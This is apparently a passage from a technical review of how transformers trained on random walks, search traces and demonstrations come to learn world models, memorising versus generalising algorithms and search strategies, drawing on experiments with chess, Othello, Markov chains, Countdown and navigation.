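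Both groups edited the model trained on random games. But the kind of data can't explain their disagreement, because Karvonen's edits worked in a model trained on human chess games. He found a piece the model was about to move and deleted it from the activations without changing the moves in the input. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the board without that piece, up from 41%.

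The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited the board in an Othello model one layer at a time. Edits in the middle layers changed the predicted moves, but edits in the last two had no effect, although probes read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. The model has presumably computed its move by then and no longer uses the board. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, so they may have tested a leftover copy of the board.

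An experiment on a language model trained by reinforcement learning shows that the last layers can still influence the move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) copied activations between pairs of boards with different best moves. Copying them at layer 25 of 28 switched the model's answer to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, while copying them at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. But this replaced the whole vector, which may contain the chosen move itself that late in the network, so the result doesn't show that the model was still using the board at that layer.

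Balogh and Jelasity's probes also used the labels "white" and "black", which Nanda and colleagues found poorly matched how the Othello model represents discs. In chess, probes with these labels predicted the board state fairly well, but the directions they found may not be the ones the model uses.

The tests also measure different things. An edit shows that changing the board inside the model changes its moves, whereas Balogh and Jelasity mostly tested whether a wrong board causes illegal moves. A model could have the right board and still misapply a rule, for example by moving a piece that shields the king from check. Mistakes of this kind made up a larger share of the errors against the error-seeking opponent than against the other opponents. In Manhattan, by contrast, most of the large random-walk model's illegal turns came from losing track of the taxi's position.

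Nanda and colleagues also found signs that a model may have more than one way to find legal moves. From about the middle of an Othello game, their model sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the model's internal board still worked in late positions, leaving only 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use both methods. A more direct test of the chess models would be to train "mine" and "yours" probes on the middle layers of all 24 models and edit the board there. This would also show whether models trained on random games and models trained on expert games differ in how much they rely on the board.

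## Why random walks alone do not guarantee a general algorithm

Transformers trained only on random walks can learn quite different algorithms. Much depends on how many worlds the walks come from. A network can store a few worlds in its weights, but with many worlds it may learn to work out the current one from its input.

### One known circle

*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (Shi and Cao, 2025) studies the simplest case, a single world. A walker on a circle of numbered nodes moves clockwise with probability *p* and anticlockwise otherwise. The network is given the nodes visited so far and has to predict the next one. Only the last node is relevant to the prediction, and no predictor can be right more often than max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

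Their network has one attention layer, which computes

scores for the next node = V × (weighted average of the visited nodes),

where the vector for each node has a 1 in that node's place and zeros elsewhere. Shi and Cao prove that if *p* is strictly between 0 and 1 and the walk is long enough, training puts almost all the attention on the last node. Up to a scale factor, the matrix V approaches the circle's table of transition probabilities. With six nodes and *p* = 1/2, for example, V gives nodes 2 and 4 equal scores when the walker is at node 3. The network has an in-weights map of the circle, which would be useless if someone renumbered the nodes.

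Training starts with all parameters at zero, so the network at first gives every visited node the same weight. On a random walk, this average carries a little information about where the walker is. That is enough to give V roughly the right pattern. Attending to the last node then becomes more useful, which improves V further.

This process never starts if the walker always moves in the same direction (*p* = 0 or 1) and the number of visited nodes is a multiple of the circle's size. The walk has then visited every node equally often, so the average is the same wherever the walker is. Shi and Cao prove that the network's accuracy then stays at chance with any loss function and any learning rate. In their experiments with six nodes, the network reached the best possible accuracy of about 50% on random walks but stayed near 17% on the perfectly predictable ones. Small random starting values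 didn't fully solve the problem. The network learned the random walks in about 400 updates but still hadn't reached 100% on the predictable ones after 1,000.

Random moves can therefore make a world easier to learn, which gives some support to the exploration view. But the complete failure depends on the starting values and the length of the walk. If the walker continued two steps past a full circle, some nodes would appear more often than others, and the average would reveal the walker's position.

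The problem also occurs in tasks other than walks. Shi and Cao asked a similar network which fruit the speaker prefers, given either "I prefer an apple to an orange" or the same sentence with the fruits swapped. Both versions contain the same words, so their averages are identical. Accuracy was still around 50% after 100 updates. In the same number of updates, the network learned to name the most frequent fruit in a list, a task for which the average is informative.

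### Many chains and four strategies

With several worlds, the network must also identify which one the current walk comes from. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment that Gibson and colleagues later used for circuit tracing. Each world is a 10-state Markov chain with a randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. The researchers draw K tables before training and keep them fixed. For each training sequence, they pick one of the K chains and generate a new random walk from it, so the network almost never trains on the same walk twice. Changing K changes the number of worlds but not how the walks are generated.

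The network can infer the transition probabilities or recognise a memorised chain, in each case using single states or pairs of neighbouring states. Gibson and colleagues used these four strategies as ideal predictors.

Suppose there are only two states, and the input is A B A A B A. A network that infers from single states predicts B as the next state with probability 1/3, because two of the six states are B. A network that infers from pairs uses the states that followed the three earlier A's, which were B, A and B, so it predicts B with probability 2/3.

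To see what a memorising network would predict, suppose it has stored two chains, each with states A and B. Chain 1 switches state with probability 0.8 at every step. Chain 2 goes from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.4, so it spends two thirds of its time in A.

Judging by single states, four As and two Bs have a likelihood of (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.016 under chain 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² ≈ 0.022 under chain 2. Chain 1 then gets a weight of 0.42, and the probability of B is

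0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45.

If we judge by pairs, the five moves have a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.082 under chain 1 and only 0.005 under chain 2. Chain 1 therefore gets a weight of 0.94, and the probability of B rises to 0.76.

| Probability that B comes next | From single states | From pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the input | 33% | 67% |
| From memorised chains | 45% | 76% |

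If the walk does come from chain 1, memorising with pairs gets closest to the true 80% after only six states. Inference needs a longer input to get that close. The ideal version of inference adds one imaginary observation of each possible move, so its estimate here is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%, which is closer to 50% than the 2/3 given by the raw counts.

Memorising fails on a new chain, however long the input is. Suppose both states in a third chain are equally likely to follow any state. A long walk from this chain fits chain 2 better than chain 1, so the memorising network would keep giving B a probability of about 20% after an A. An estimate from pair counts would approach the correct 50%.

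### How the network infers or recognises a chain

The circuit for inferring from pairs, which researchers call an induction head, uses attention in both layers. At each position, the first layer copies the previous state into the residual stream. The second layer attends to positions where this stored state matches the current state, and averages the states there. In A B A A B A, the current state is A. The second, fourth and fifth states each follow an A, and they are B, A and B, so the average is two thirds B.

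The circuit for memorising with pairs starts in the same way, but its second layer doesn't look for matches. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second layer's attention averages these vectors over the whole input, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state:

φ = average of λ(previous state, state)

prediction = ψ(current state, φ).

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector because it identifies the chain. The vector λ can't be the sum of one vector for each of the two states, because the average would then depend only on how often each state occurs, and the information about pairs would be lost.

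In a test of this account, patching the task vector from a walk on one chain into the network's run on a walk from another chain made the network predict with the first chain's transition table. Results from linear decoders also suggested that the task vector encodes how likely each stored chain is, not the transition probabilities themselves.

The same kind of circuit can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version without an induction head and trained it on a very large number of chains. When the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each possible move between 10 states, this network predicted new chains almost as well as an ideal pair counter. Researchers therefore still need to test a network on new worlds, because finding a task vector doesn't prove that it has memorised the ones it was trained on.

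### The race between two circuits

Early in training, networks infer from single states for almost any number of chains. With few chains, they then begin to memorise, recognising the chain from single states at first and gradually using pairs of states. With more than about 94 chains, an induction head suddenly forms and they infer from pairs. Park and colleagues found a similar jump at around 64 chains.

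Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold of 94 as a race between circuits. If two circuits give the next state the probabilities π(a) and π(b), the network's prediction is roughly

π = θ × π(a) + (1 − θ) × π(b),

where θ is the weight of circuit a. Training changes θ in proportion to π(a) − π(b), so the circuit that already predicts better gains weight. The other circuit then receives a weaker training signal, even if it would eventually have become the better one. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form at any K above the threshold. With more than 94 chains, the induction head usually wins.

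Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. This change shouldn't have moved the threshold if the network switched to inference only because it ran out of storage. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, raised the threshold about tenfold. The outcome also depended on the random seed. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others never did, with few in between.

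Random walks help the induction head form. Its two parts are of little use without each other, so training could easily stall. But averaged over random chains, a walk is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps before, so attending to the previous state lowers the loss a little from the start. When Gibson and colleagues removed this tendency from a simplified network's training data, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first.

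Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, had already found such a race in a simpler task. Their network had to label an item that also appeared, with its label, earlier in the input. It could either memorise the labels of all K items or look up the answer in the input. They found that the time to memorise the labels grows as K^0.7, while the time to learn the lookup grows in proportion to the input length, ℓ. The number of items above which the network learns the lookup first should therefore grow as ℓ^(1/0.7), or about ℓ^1.43. In their experiments, the exponent was 1.41.

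### Why generalisation can appear and then vanish

A network that learns an induction head before it memorises the training chains can still lose it later. Recognising a known chain takes fewer observations than estimating its probabilities, so memorising gives a lower loss on the training chains. If training continues, the network slowly switches from estimating probabilities from the sequence to using memorised tables, and it gets worse at predicting new chains. When Park and colleagues trained on 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps and later rose again, while the error on the training chains did not.

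Gibson and colleagues estimate that this happens up to about 7,000 chains. Beyond that, the network can't store enough tables for memorising to beat inference, so it should go on generalising however long it trains. They derived this limit indirectly, from how long networks took to reach a lower training loss than pair-based inference allows. That time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². A second estimate, from the share of chains that networks had memorised, put the limit at about 5,000.

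In the minimal network, the limit depended mainly on the second MLP and on the size of the task vector. Removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the first MLP hardly changed it. Turning a task vector into the right transition table seems to be harder than recognising the chain.

Generalisation can also fade when memorising doesn't improve predictions, as in Nguyen and Reddy's task, where looking up the label is always correct. They attribute the fading to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters used for the lookup. As the network memorises more labels, the lookup contributes less to lowering the loss, and eventually nothing offsets the shrinkage. In their simplified model, the lookup didn't fade without weight decay.

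The algorithm researchers find in a network may depend on when they stop training. Two networks trained on the same random walks could seem to support opposite views if one trained for much longer.

### The same switch in regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) first described this kind of threshold, in a task without walks. Each input contained up to 16 points x with noisy values y = w·x + noise, and the transformer had to predict y for each x from the earlier pairs. The eight-dimensional vector w came from a fixed set of M training vectors, which correspond to the K chains.

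The memorising solution averages the M stored vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the input well. The generalising solution is ridge regression, a standard way of estimating w from the data alone:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the points, y contains their values, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

An eight-layer transformer switched to something like ridge regression between 16,384 and 32,768 training vectors, and a smaller transformer switched between 2,048 and 4,096. Training on more examples of each vector made the transformer memorise more below this threshold, but above it made the predictions more like ridge regression, even on new tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and making the smaller transformer deeper or wider raised it.

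Comparing a network's predictions with those of the two solutions doesn't always reveal which one it learned. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, had networks continue an input many times and estimated the underlying task from each completed sequence. They found the effect of the number of tasks and the fading of generalisation in regression, Markov chains and balls drawn from urns. With urns, the switch between solutions was visible in these estimates but not in the predictions.

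Their networks briefly resembled the generalising solution with only eight Markov chains, far below Gibson and colleagues' threshold of 94. But the test inputs were only eight states long, too short for predictions from pair counts to differ much from a uniform guess. This early stage may therefore not involve an induction head.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. They treat a network's predictions as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising solutions. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

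η = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β).

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising solutions on training sequences, and C_G and C_M are their complexities. The researchers estimate each solution's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the predictions of trained networks.

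Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the generalising solution because it doesn't have to store any tasks. The first term grows with training, since the memorising solution has the lower loss. The two solutions have equal weight when η = 0, which happens at

N* = [log 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γ × (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks makes the memorising solution more complex and usually reduces its advantage in loss. Both changes delay memorisation. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving the loss advantage would make N* 16 times as large.

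With only these three constants, the formula closely matched networks trained for different lengths of time on different numbers of tasks. For regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in their predictions. In wider networks, the fitted complexity penalty was smaller and memorisation was more common.

Raventós and colleagues argued that above a threshold number of tasks, further training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on urns still drift slowly towards memorising, even with many tasks. On their account, the time needed to memorise can become practically infinite once the two solutions make almost the same predictions, so a network that seems to generalise permanently may just not have trained long enough to memorise.

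Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on regression, classification and urns, but not on Markov chains with all four strategies. It also predicts the same odds for every network trained on the same tasks for the same time, so it can't explain why different random seeds led to opposite results at 94 chains, which the race explains better.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether competing circuits are needed. They applied kernel regression to Raventós and colleagues' task. This method predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity, so it can't develop circuits. Yet as the amount of training data increases, its performance on new tasks also improves at first and then gets worse.

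Kernel regression learns the simpler parts of the memorising solution first, starting with the average training task. It then learns products of a coordinate of the new point, a coordinate of an earlier point and that earlier point's value. Together, these parts approximate ridge regression. It learns the more complicated parts last, and these pull its predictions towards individual training tasks. Turnbull and Simon conclude that a model that generalises on this task is just underfitting the memorising solution.

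The complicated parts reflect how the set of training tasks differs from a Gaussian distribution. When Turnbull and Simon removed these differences without changing the number of tasks, transformers took much longer to memorise. The number of worlds may therefore matter less than whether they have peculiarities a network can exploit. This doesn't refute the race account for Markov chains, where Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold by changing how fast one circuit learned. On both accounts, a network that generalises to new worlds has not reached the lowest possible loss on its training worlds.

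### What carries over to navigation

Random walks can teach a model a good map of one world without teaching it a general method for mapping new ones. The Manhattan random-walk models, for example, were trained on a single city, and nothing in their training required a method for mapping others. Memorising the streets was their best strategy, and it isn't a shortcut in the sense used for expert routes. In the grid experiments, the Foraging model's success on new grids may be due as much to the fresh node names in every sequence as to its random moves.

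Researchers could separate the effect of random walks from the effect of varied names by training networks on random walks through a 4×4 grid, labelled with one of K fixed sets of names, and varying K. A network could memorise the 48 possible moves for each set and recognise the set from the first few names in a walk. If the Markov results also hold here, networks trained with few sets should fail on new ones, even though their training walks are as random as those of networks trained with many.

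The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 depend on the network and the number of states, so they won't carry over to other setups. Training on more worlds also doesn't always help. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated the error of a simplified attention network on regression. More training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks resembled them, but could raise it when the test tasks were of a kind that was weakly represented in training. By analogy, adding cities with rectangular blocks to the training data might not help a model navigate a city with winding streets.

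Markov chains also lack the geometry of a map. Each row of the transition table is drawn independently, so knowing what follows state A doesn't help predict what follows state B. On a grid, a predictor can use the geometry to work out where an edge leads before ever using it. An induction head that only counts pairs is a general method for Markov chains, but on a grid it would only copy moves it had already seen. These chains also have no illegal moves, since any state can follow any other.

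Finally, the chains have no goals, so there are no shortest paths or expert data to compare with the random walks. These experiments therefore can't show what a transformer would learn from expert routes through many worlds. The maze models of Spies and colleagues, which learned from shortest paths through many mazes, are better evidence on that question.

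## Whether mistakes and backtracking in the data help

A shortest path or a clean solution leaves out the alternatives that a search tried and rejected. Researchers can include them by training a model on traces, which write out the steps of a search, including its dead ends. A trace with mistakes gives the model examples of how to recover from a wrong step, but it also trains the model to take wrong steps.

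### Solutions and searches in Countdown

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of the two kinds of data, using the number puzzle Countdown. In one example, the model has to combine 74, 24, 36 and 44 to reach 18. A clean solution has three operations: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A search for the same puzzle tries five first operations and five continuations of each, producing 30 partial results before it reaches 18 by a different route (74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, 30 − 12 = 18).

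Two transformers, each with 250 million parameters, learned from the same 500,000 puzzles. One was trained on a solution to every puzzle, without mistakes or backtracking. The other was trained on searches by twelve simple programs, which solved only 57% of the puzzles. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles, and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73%.

To find out whether the search-trained model was copying one of the programs, Gandhi and colleagues compared the states, or sets of remaining numbers, that each visited:

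overlap = (states visited by both) ÷ (states in the longer of the two searches).

The overlap was highest, at 0.57, with a depth-first search guided by how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. It was lowest, at 0.27, with a breadth-first search that used the same guide and kept five options at a time. They conclude that the model didn't mainly use any one program's strategy. But it may still have been copying, because a model that imitated a randomly chosen program on each puzzle would also have only a moderate average overlap with each of the twelve.

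The search-trained model also used more computation, both in training and at test time. Both models trained for the same number of updates, but searches are much longer than solutions, so each update on searches contained more tokens. At test time, the search-trained model could try many combinations, while the model trained on solutions had one attempt. If attempts were independent and all puzzles equally hard, a model with a success rate of 25.73% would solve 59% of them within three attempts.

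*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of model using the same amount of computation at test time. The solution-trained model used it for many separate attempts, and the search-trained model used it for one long search. The solution-trained model consistently did better on Countdown, but the search-trained model did better on hard Sudokus.

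Puzzle size may explain the difference. Countdown with four numbers has only 1,152 possible search paths, and the solution-trained model solved most puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and a single wrong digit ruins an attempt. Separate attempts help only if something can check the answers, which is easy in both games.

On Countdown, the search-trained model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles where the program that generated its data made many. The solution-trained model didn't show this pattern, and had apparently learned which operations were promising, perhaps by doing some search within a single forward pass. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of the written searches, the search-trained model did about as well as the solution-trained one. They suggest that writing out every step discourages a model from working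 things out internally. Shorter traces also let a model try more combinations before it reaches its length limit, which could explain part of the improvement.

### Three ways to search the same graph

Training examples that contain searches differ from those that contain only solutions in length as well as content. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) instead compares different searches for the same answer. Its graphs have up to seven layers after the start, with at most six nodes in each inner layer. Edges lead only to the next layer and have weights between 1 and 5. A transformer with 28.5 million parameters receives the list of edges, writes a trace and then gives a route from start to goal with the lowest total weight.

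Each step of a trace extends an earlier route by one node and gives the correct total cost. Once the search finds a lower-cost route to a node, it stops extending the higher-cost one. The training traces therefore contain no false statements, and their only "mistakes" are routes that the search later replaces.

A parameter called η controls the order of the search. Whenever several edges are open, the search picks one with a probability proportional to

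e^(−η × layer).

At η = 5, an edge is about 148 times as likely to come next as an edge one layer deeper, so the search finishes each layer before it starts the next. This is dynamic programming, which finds the shortest path to every node in one layer and uses those results to find the paths to the next. At η = −5, the deeper edge is the more likely one by the same factor, so the search follows one path to the end before it backtracks. At η = 0, every open edge is equally likely to come next.

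| η | Order of the search | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Layer by layer | 33 |
| 0 | Random | 43 |
| −5 | Depth-first | 58 |

Alberghi and colleagues print two traces that their trained models wrote for the same ten-node graph. It has these edges, with costs in brackets:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2), 2 (2), 3 (1) |
| 1 | 6 (1) |
| 2 | 4 (1), 5 (2) |
| 3 | 4 (1), 5 (1) |
| 4 | 7 (1), 8 (2) |
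| 5 | 7 (1), 8 (2) |
| 6 | 7 (1), 8 (1) |
| 7 | 9 (1) |
| 8 | 9 (2) |

The traces begin as follows:

| Step | Layer by layer | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2, cost 2 | 0–2, cost 2 |
| 2 | 0–1, cost 2 | 0–2–5, cost 4 |
| 3 | 0–3, cost 1 | 0–2–5–8, cost 6 |
| 4 | 0–1–6, cost 3 | 0–2–5–8–9, cost 8 |
| 5 | 0–3–5, cost 2 | 0–2–5–7, cost 5 |
| 6 | 0–2–4, cost 3 | 0–2–5–7–9, cost 6 |

The depth-first search reaches the goal after four steps, but by a high-weight route. At step 13, it finds that going through node 3 reduces the total weight of the route to node 5 from 4 to 2, so it has to recompute the routes beyond node 5. It finds a lowest-weight route, 0–3–5–7–9 with a total weight of 4, at step 15 and finishes after 24 steps. The layer-by-layer search finds the lowest-weight route to node 5 before going any further. It uses each of the 16 edges once and finds another route with a total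 weight of 4, 0–3–4–7–9.

When the models were trained on 128 million tokens each, the one trained on depth-first traces found the route with the lowest total weight most often, followed by the layer-by-layer model and then the random-order model. The depth-first model did best even though its traces were longer, which meant it saw about a third fewer graphs. When Alberghi and colleagues trained the depth-first and layer-by-layer models on the same number of graphs, about 200,000, the gap between them was larger. They averaged their results over five random seeds.

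### Length and predictability

Longer traces give a model more computation before it answers, so the depth-first model could have benefited from length alone. To test this, Alberghi and colleagues lengthened the layer-by-layer traces to an average of 65 steps in two ways. In one version, they repeated every step immediately, which made the model slightly worse. In the other, each completed step had a 1/2 chance of being ignored and repeated later. The model trained on these traces got stuck in loops when it always chose its most probable token, writing 231 steps on average and finding the cheapest route only 18% of the time.

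Much of that failure came from the way the model generated its traces. Drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities raised accuracy to 81% and cut the average length to 74 steps. A moderate amount of randomness also improved the random-order model, from 82% to as much as 87%. Without randomness, this model's traces averaged 62 steps, closer to the depth-first average than to the 43 in its own training data.

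Alberghi and colleagues attribute the ranking to next-token confidence, the average probability that a model gives to the tokens it writes. Confidence was higher for the depth-first model than for the layer-by-layer model, and low for the random-order model. In a depth-first trace, each step usually continues the one before it, which makes the next step easier to predict.

In the ten-node graph, a layer-by-layer search can take the edges within each layer in any order, which allows 3! × 5! × 6! × 2! = 1,036,800 different traces. The order alone therefore carries about 20 bits, or 1.25 bits per step. The printed depth-first trace involves one choice among three edges and eight choices between two, and the other steps are forced. Its total is therefore log₂ 3 + 8 ≈ 9.6 bits, or 0.4 bits per step.

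Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the steps in the traces didn't help, even though half of the resulting steps are easily predicted copies of the previous one. Predictable steps presumably help only if they give the model practice at something it needs for the answer, such as adding costs. A useful further control would be a layer-by-layer trace that takes the edges in a fixed order, which would make it both short and predictable. If a model trained on such traces beat the depth-first model, the original result would have been due to the random order within layers rather than to backtracking.

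Calling data "exploratory" usually implies both that they are inefficient, because they include places and steps that an optimal solution would skip, and that they are unpredictable, because many different moves can follow the same situation. Depth-first traces, however, are inefficient but fairly predictable, and they worked best. The worst results came from random-order traces, which are shorter but much less predictable.

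Unpredictable moves in random walks can help by pushing a model to learn which moves are legal. A model that writes out a search also has to track which edges are still open, but learning to expect a random order doesn't help it find the lowest-weight route.

Depth-first traces are hard to learn in some formats, however. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, trained transformers to write out the order in which a search visits the nodes of a tree. The models learned breadth-first order easily because the trace contained a queue of the nodes to visit next. They failed to learn depth-first order because they had to collect the list of visited branches from many earlier positions. A model that recalled each branch correctly 98% of the time, for example, would get a list of 30 branches entirely right only 55% of the time. Listing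 the visited branches at every step solved the problem. Alberghi and colleagues' traces repeat the whole current route and its cost at every step, and their nodes have at most six outgoing edges, so their models had less to collect.

### Mistakes that an expert corrects

Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, studied mistakes in movement instead of written reasoning. They used ten 20×20 grids, each with rectangular zones that carry a penalty for entering. An expert takes the best route around these zones. A novice ignores them, and once it has spent two consecutive moves in a zone, the expert takes over and completes the route. For each grid, they trained one transformer on 100,000 expert routes and another on 100,000 novice routes with the expert's corrections. Each transformer had 17.6 million parameters.

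Both kinds of model did well when the direct route was safe. When it led through a penalty zone, the expert-trained models generally went around, while the models trained on corrected routes reached the goal but often went through the zone. But when the route started inside a zone, the expert-trained models failed to produce valid routes, while the others usually reached the goal and sometimes took the best route.

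Coverage can explain this result. Every cell has its own token, and the experts almost never entered the penalized cells, so the expert-trained models had little chance to learn how those cells connect to the rest of the grid. The corrected routes do include those cells. Models trained on these routes were more robust after a bad start, but they also learned to enter the penalized cells, as the novice did.

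Labels reduced this problem. Yu and colleagues marked which parts of each route came from a novice and which from an expert, and asked the model for an expert route. With only 500 pure expert routes among 100,000, models trained with labels found the best route around the zones 30% of the time, while models trained without labels almost never did. But models trained with labels on every route failed completely when they weren't asked for an expert route. Leaving out some labels during training fixed this.

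The corrections themselves also helped. When expert routes made up 5% of the data or less, models learned more from corrected novices than from uncorrected ones, even when Yu and colleagues matched the total number of tokens.

### Explorers and experts who know the way

An expert's route can also be hard to learn from because the expert knows something the model doesn't. In a pilot experiment, *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) trained models to find objects in simulated homes. The "oracle" demonstrations took the shortest path to an object whose location was known from the start. In the others, one of three explorers used depth images to search the home until the object came into view. The first explorer always went to the nearest edge of the area it had seen. The second, the topological explorer, gave extra weight to the openings of unseen regions, such as doorways. The third chose at random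 from the same candidate destinations.

The model was a transformer. Carlson fine-tuned InternVLA-N1-System2, which, according to *VLNVerse* (2025), builds on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a pretrained model for images and text. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model stopped within a metre of the object, averaged over five training runs:

| Training data | Unseen homes | Unseen kinds of object |
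|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Oracle | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Random explorer | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Nearest-edge explorer | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Topological explorer | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In unseen homes, training on the topological explorer's data worked better than training on the oracle's in all five runs. For unseen kinds of object, there was no clear difference. Carlson's explanation is that the oracle walks straight towards an object the model can't see yet, so its routes contain no examples of searching.

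The amount of data differed too. The topological explorer's demonstrations contained about 54,700 steps, while the oracle's 455 demonstrations contained about 18,000, or roughly 39 each. All the models trained for 3,000 updates, so the explorer-trained model didn't train for longer, but it had more varied examples. A fairer comparison would give the oracle enough extra routes to match the explorer's number of steps.

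Carlson attributes the random explorer's weaker result to unpredictability, since the same map could lead to different moves. This explanation would fit Alberghi and colleagues' findings, but the details don't clearly support it. Models trained on the random explorer's data saw the object and came within a metre of it about as often as those trained on the topological explorer's data, but they failed more often because they didn't stop there.

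*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti et al., 2025) did control for the number of steps, but it used a recurrent network rather than a transformer. People played a maze game either with a full view or with everything except their immediate surroundings hidden, though the recordings always included the full view. Routes averaged 29 steps with the full view and 52 without it. The network trained on the longer, exploratory routes did better in new mazes, even when the researchers gave the other network more than twice as many routes to match the total number of steps.

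They explain this with an upper bound on the error in new tasks, one term of which grows with

√(I/m),

where m is the number of training tasks and I measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour draws on information about the specific task. Halving I lowers this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. But hiding too much makes the demonstrations worse. In a second experiment, people steered a robot arm to insert square and star-shaped pegs, and the researchers tested the trained robot on a plus-shaped one. It succeeded 20% of the time when the demonstrators had a clear view, 96% when the images had moderate noise and 21% when the noise was heavy. With heavy noise, the demonstrators themselves succeeded only 58% of the time.

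### Evidence from inside the models

The studies of Countdown, layered graphs, corrected novices and navigation infer what their models learned from the models' outputs, without examining activations. Their results therefore show which data lead to better answers, but not whether models trained on different traces use different internal methods. Alberghi and colleagues suspect that a new circuit forms in the depth-first model around the start of its second pass through the data, when the share of steps whose cost matches the route jumps from 33% to 97%, but they leave testing this to future work.

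Other researchers have examined the internals of models trained on searches. In preliminary experiments for *ChainSearch* (2026), a model trained directly on the traces of a guided search made arithmetic errors and wrote inconsistent states. The researchers therefore trained it first on random searches that had valid steps and backtracking but didn't have to reach the target. Probes could then predict from the activations whether the final answer would be correct, and their accuracy increased as the trace went on. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer trained on Sudoku traces with backtracking, in which the solver made its choices in random order. To find out whether the backtracking matters, researchers would have to run the same analyses on models trained on clean solutions.

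Phua and colleagues tested the procedure more specifically, though without reading activations. Their transformers learned from records of a program solving logic puzzles by trial and error. At each step, the model decided whether to continue or backtrack, while other software updated the puzzle and exposed contradictions. The right decision depends only on the puzzle's current state, but the model could make different decisions when two different histories led to the same state, as a path-dependent algorithm would. Blocking its attention to earlier decisions made its choices identical in these cases. Of the remedies they tested, only this one made the model decide based on the current state, so training on records of backtracking wasn't enough to teach it to ignore how it had reached that state.

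## Whether later training can replace the algorithm

Nearly all the models described so far learned from sequences prepared in advance. Developers of language models usually add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own sequences and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A model that first learned from narrow demonstrations could therefore explore, and might replace a poor method with a better one.

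Later training can improve a model's accuracy or its representations, such as its internal map, without changing its algorithm, the procedure that turns those representations into moves. After Baumgartner and colleagues fine-tuned the grid model on random walks, it became more accurate and its activations looked more like a grid, but it seemed to keep its path-dependent algorithm.

### What the demonstrations leave open

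The most relevant study of path-finding is *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The study trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on paths through a fixed directed graph of 100 nodes, in which each possible edge had a 15% chance of being present. Each training sequence named a start and a target, then listed the nodes on a path between them. The training set contained ten random-walk paths for each of about 20% of the connected start-target pairs, and the other pairs were kept for testing.

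They assume that the network's prediction depends only on the target and the current node, which its attention patterns roughly support. Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times the training paths move from node j to node k when the target is i. They prove that the lowest training loss requires

P(next node is k) = N(i, j, k) ÷ (sum of N(i, j, k′) over all nodes k′).

The network therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data. If a target and a current node never appear together in the data, the sum is zero and any prediction gives the same loss.

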